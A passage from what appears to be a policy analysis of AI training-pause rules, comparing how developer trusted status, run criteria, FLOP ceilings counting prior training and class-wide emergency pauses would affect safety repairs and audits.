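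If instead nobody notices the problem, the outcome depends on how status and run criteria are combined. Where status sets the audit rate, every developer in the country can start such runs at once, and officials learn of the danger only from audits or accidents. Where a run must meet the criteria and its developer must also have trusted status, only the two vetted laboratories can start one. Where status speeds review, officials may find a bad sandbox at an unvetted company during the full review, but the trusted laboratory, which has the stronger model, gets the faster review, which is more likely to miss the problem.

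A class can also be too narrow. All four laws in the first table count the computation used in a model's original training along with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This is sensible in a disclosure law, because developers can't avoid their duties by splitting the work, but in a pause it could make repairs impossible. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model is already at 300 times a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so even an urgent repair of 10²⁰ FLOP would be illegal.

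That mistake would stop everyone if the rules require both tests, or if they use developer status only to speed review or set the audit rate. If either test is enough, vetted laboratories could continue their repairs, but an unvetted company with the same fault in its model could not fix it. This is the best argument for letting status alone authorize some runs, though a separate class for safety repairs would solve the problem without giving the laboratories permission for anything else.

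Counting only the new run creates the opposite problem. A developer could train one model in ten stages of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and reach 9 × 10²⁴ without any stage crossing the ceiling. The rule could instead ignore training from before the pause and add up everything since. A repair of 10²⁰ FLOP would then be legal, but the second of those ten stages would be illegal because it would push the total over the ceiling.

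Any class of runs may turn out to be badly defined, so the regulator also needs a fast way to close one. The emergency power in the House bill applies to one developer's model, and an initial order lasts 45 days. If a training method proved dangerous at one company, officials would have to issue a separate order against each other company using it. MIRI's draft is better because it lets the agency pause a whole class of runs. If the same law also grants trusted status, a class-wide pause should bind trusted developers too, including any runs they have already started.
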